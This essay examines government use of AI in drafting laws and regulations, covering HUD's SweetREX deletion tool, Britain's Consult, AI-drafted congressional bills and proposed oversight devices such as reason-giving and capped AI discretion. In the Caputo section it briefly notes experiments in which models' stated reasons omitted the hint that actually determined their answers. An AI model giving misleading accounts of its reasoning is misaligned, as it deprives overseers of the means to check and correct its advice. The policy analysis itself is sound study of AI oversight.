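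Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, but some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. Council members could have amended any of it, but nobody told them that ChatGPT had written it, so they presumably trusted it as much as they would have trusted Spell's own work. Spell himself made the clearest mistake when he failed to hold a public hearing that state law required for a zoning decision. He then asked ChatGPT to reword a reply to residents "without sound like we broke the law".

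Congressional staff and outside groups now write bills with Claude and ChatGPT. Expert lawyers in the US House Office of Legislative Counsel correct these drafts, which adds to their work. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) cites a person who has advised the office and told Politico that its lawyers could write such bills from scratch in less time than it takes to fix them. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists wrong terms and incorrect citations among the errors.

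Requests to the office rose 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Gizmodo. AI is probably not the only cause, because the office was already preparing nearly three times as many bills as members introduced in 2023–24. But lobby groups used to have to pay a lawyer to produce a plausible draft. If AI can now produce one in minutes, most of the effort falls on the 78 attorneys who check it, 58 per cent of whom have less than ten years' experience.

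### A tool that made deletion the default

In summer 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, offered the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) a tool called SweetREX. The tool compared each section of HUD's regulations with the law it was based on and recommended keeping or deleting all or part of the section. Attorneys would review the recommendations and HUD staff would make the final decision.

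The procedure favoured deletion. In its *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), HUD instructed staff to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Reviewers could accept a proposed deletion by selecting "agree", but had to write three or four sentences of reasons to keep a section that the tool had marked for deletion. They needed to write only one sentence to delete a section that the tool had marked to keep.

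Courts also make agencies explain their rules, and in Stephenson's model the effort is useful because an agency makes it only for rules it values highly. At HUD, however, the reviewer had to write the reasons for keeping a section, and the benefit of keeping it went to the public. If keeping a section is worth 1 to the reviewer and 100 to tenants, and writing the reasons takes effort worth 2, the reviewer lets the deletion stand.

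Three of the tool's nine criteria also required policy judgements, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its benefits. The spreadsheet still listed the result under the heading "Statutorily Required", as if it were a legal finding.

The tool covered 1,083 sections in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. A HUD employee told the Washington Post that the tool had made several errors about what the statutes allowed, according to The Daily Beast. HUD replied that it did not intend to replace its staff's judgement. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a source said the documents do not show whether HUD rescinded any rule because of the tool. The Treasury has reported a tool that also finds rules to rescind and drafts the paperwork, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model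 Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

The Transportation Department has also planned to use AI to write new rules. ProPublica reports that in December 2025 a presenter told the department's staff that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Gemini's sample appeared to lack the text of the regulation itself. The department's general counsel later told colleagues, "We want good enough." Tech Policy Press objects that models would then make decisions instead of supporting the people who make them.

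Outsiders would struggle to find out which rules agencies had written with the help of AI. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the legal scholar Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI for particular rules and that AI text can pass undetected. Opponents who suspect improper use therefore lack the facts they need to challenge a rule on that ground.

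### Sorting 50,000 responses in Britain

The British government built a tool called Consult to sort public responses to proposed policies into themes. Its role is much narrower than SweetREX's. According to *Consult*, a record from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), the tool makes no decisions, civil servants review its analysis, and users can edit any output they disagree with.

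The department tested Consult against two policy advisers who had worked on the original consultation, using a senior colleague's answers as the standard. Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for the advisers. The advisers matched each other only 62 per cent of the time, so part of the gap reflects how much the task depends on judgement.

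In 2025 the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to match. If it had matched each group 59 per cent of the time, independently, it would have matched at least one of them 83 per cent of the time. On a fairer measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and they scored 0.74 against each other. By this measure Consult did at least as well as the experts, but its lead was smaller than in the first comparison.

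Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can hardly have reread them all. Checking a sample is enough for counting opinions, but sorting by theme could hide a comment that exposes a factual error, and one such comment can matter more than 10,000 that repeat a common view. The review team also read stakeholders' responses in detail, which should have caught such comments from organized groups, but perhaps not from an unknown engineer.

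No serious failure has come to light. In July 2026 demand for Consult exceeded capacity, and the government planned a full rollout for 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). Several US agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, are using or testing AI to handle public comments. Former officials warn that courts could overturn the resulting rules, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

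### Caputo's lessons from agency law

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply the law of agencies to AI advisers. Caputo asks what the legal controls on expert agencies imply for letting AI systems decide how to govern AI, though most of the argument would apply to other subjects.

Caputo would delegate to AI only for specific and limited purposes. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo argues that an AI system should likewise have a clear aim and a defined task. He suggests that people keep, or at least closely supervise, some decisions, such as what level of risk counts as critical and how the military uses autonomous AI. No regulations currently limit the use of AI to write laws or require a person to draft them, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers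 are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*.

Caputo would also require AI systems to follow a set procedure and give reasons, as agencies must. Researchers may be able to read a model's internal activity or written reasoning, which would be better evidence of its true reasons than courts get about an official's. The systems would also have to consider public comments, because the people a decision affects often know things the expert does not. Caputo thinks that with these protections, relying on a more competent adviser can be the right choice, and that AI might eventually allow better government than agencies can provide.

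In one of Caputo's examples, an AI could research and propose the threshold at which a developer must fully evaluate an AI system's risks, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. Another AI could decide where to send a limited number of safety testers, if it explained its choices and a person approved any large shift. Caputo also suggests that if access to computing power becomes essential to daily life, people may need procedural rights like those they have over public benefits.

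In the first example, if the accountable person could not also amend the threshold, the arrangement would be a closed rule, which works badly when nobody knows the adviser's bias. The proposal to require reasons looks weaker given the experiments in which models' answers often left out the hint that had determined them. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and does not offer exact rules for when to delegate.

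Broughel (2026) warns of "scrutability theater" in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, a reply to a later essay by Caputo. Broughel argues that if an agency's incentives stay the same, AI will give it better-looking justifications for decisions it would have made anyway. Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives. The HUD documents support Broughel's worry, since they include a slide with the promise that the tool's "evidence-backed flags protect you in court".

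### Where the parallel with agencies breaks down

Officials care about policy, budgets and careers, so a legislature can influence an agency by promising it more discretion in return for good work. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that when an AI system departs from what the principal wants, the causes are technical, such as biased training data or a badly specified goal. On this view, the legislature has to rely on testing and correcting the system instead.

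The company that trains the model is in effect a second principal that the agency cannot observe. SweetREX ran mainly on Gemini, so its recommendations could reflect Google's training choices as well as DOGE's instructions. In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue that this hidden influence conflicts with the duty to give reasons. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, but it cannot tell whether a model did. US agencies mostly buy AI under simplified rules for commercial goods, which make it hard to demand training data or audit logs.

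Goodwin and Salem propose that agencies negotiate such contracts individually, which would be slower. Training data alone also might not satisfy a judge, because a list of billions of documents would not show which ones influenced a particular recommendation. A contract that fixed the model version and let the agency rerun its questions would probably produce more useful evidence.

An agency may also lose the people who could do the AI's work. ProPublica reports that the Transportation Department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. One expert told Newhouse (2025) that government was seeing "more of an exodus" than an inflow of skilled staff.

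Under the loss formulas, an agency that loses its expert staff should tolerate a more biased AI adviser. Suppose the staff can estimate θ with a typical error of 0.15, so the agency loses 0.0225 when it relies on them. It should then stop following the AI if the AI's bias exceeds 0.15. If the staff leave, the agency's alternative is to pick 0.5 and lose 0.083, so it should keep following the AI until the bias reaches about 0.29. An update could therefore raise the bias from 0.15 to nearly 0.29 before the agency had reason to take its authority back.

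### How people see it

Wuttke and colleagues tested how 1,198 people in Britain reacted to these risks. Each person read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare decisions and bail assessments. Some descriptions had people doing the work, some had AI doing it with clear benefits, and others added a paragraph about one risk: that the government would come to depend on AI, that nobody could properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

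Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government by half a point and strengthened the feeling of losing control by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. When any of the risks was added, trust fell below the level for human officials. The share of people who felt a loss of control rose from 45 per cent with human officials to 82 per cent with the warning about dependence. Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

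Respondents were reacting to a paragraph they had read, and people who had used such a service might feel differently. The comparison is also uneven, because no version of the paragraph described human officials whose decisions were opaque or hard to challenge. Part of the fall in trust may come from reading about a flaw in government, whether or not the flaw involves AI.

### AI versions of the six devices

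Governments have tried few of the devices from committee and agency law on AI advisers in a deliberate way.

| Device | AI version | Closest trial so far |
|---|---|---|
| Closed rule | Officials accept or reject a model's draft but cannot edit it | None, though HUD's default deletions leaned this way |
| Opposed advisers | Two models argue for opposite sides | A drafting tool for one side only |
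| Cap on discretion | A limit on how far the model can move the decision | Simulations and past market data |
| Panel vote | Several models answer and the majority decides | Comparisons between models, without a vote |
| Reason-giving | The model gives a reason for each output | Consult, for each theme it assigns |
| Neutral office | A non-partisan body runs or checks models for the whole legislature | Tests at the Congressional Research Service |

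The Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, used a one-sided AI drafting tool called the "Byrd Bot" in January 2026 for a plan with $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The tool drafts text to comply with the Byrd Rule, which limits what a reconciliation bill may contain, and to "preempt Democrat challenges", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). If Democrats built a rival tool, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, would hear from two opposed advisers, both assisted by AI.

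For the cap, Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes an adjustable weight instead of a fixed limit. The final decision is

α × (the AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (a reference recommendation),

where the reference comes from a process that the organization has already validated. The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and rises or falls with evidence about the AI's reliability. The AI's own statement of confidence does not count as such evidence.

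Suppose the reference is 0.5, and the AI's errors average zero, do not depend on θ and have a typical size of 0.3. Following the AI fully gives a loss of 0.090 and ignoring it gives 0.083, but giving its advice a weight of 0.48 reduces the loss to 0.043. If the typical error is 0.1, the best weight is 0.89, and the loss is 0.009, only slightly below the 0.010 from following the AI fully. This device may suit AI better than people, because an agency's staff would exaggerate to offset the weight, while an AI system that does not know about the weight has no reason to. In Dixon's simulations, adjusting the weight over time worked best overall, but a simpler rule did better when the AI was consistently poor.

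The Congressional Research Service, which by law gives Congress independent research, has come closest to acting as a neutral office for AI. Over two years it tested six models on summaries of about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 3 per cent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. That figure does not show how far the rest fell short, and some of the models must now be old. Still, the service's testing contrasts with the practice in Kingsland, where ChatGPT's text could become city policy almost unchanged.

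The service plans to test five AI products in fiscal 2027: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. A vote among them would provide fewer than five independent opinions, because Copilot has relied heavily on the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT. The Library of Congress, which houses the service, has also asked for $5.4 million to build a platform for developing and managing its own models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The platform would give Congress more control over the second principal, though probably not full control if it still runs on company-trained models.
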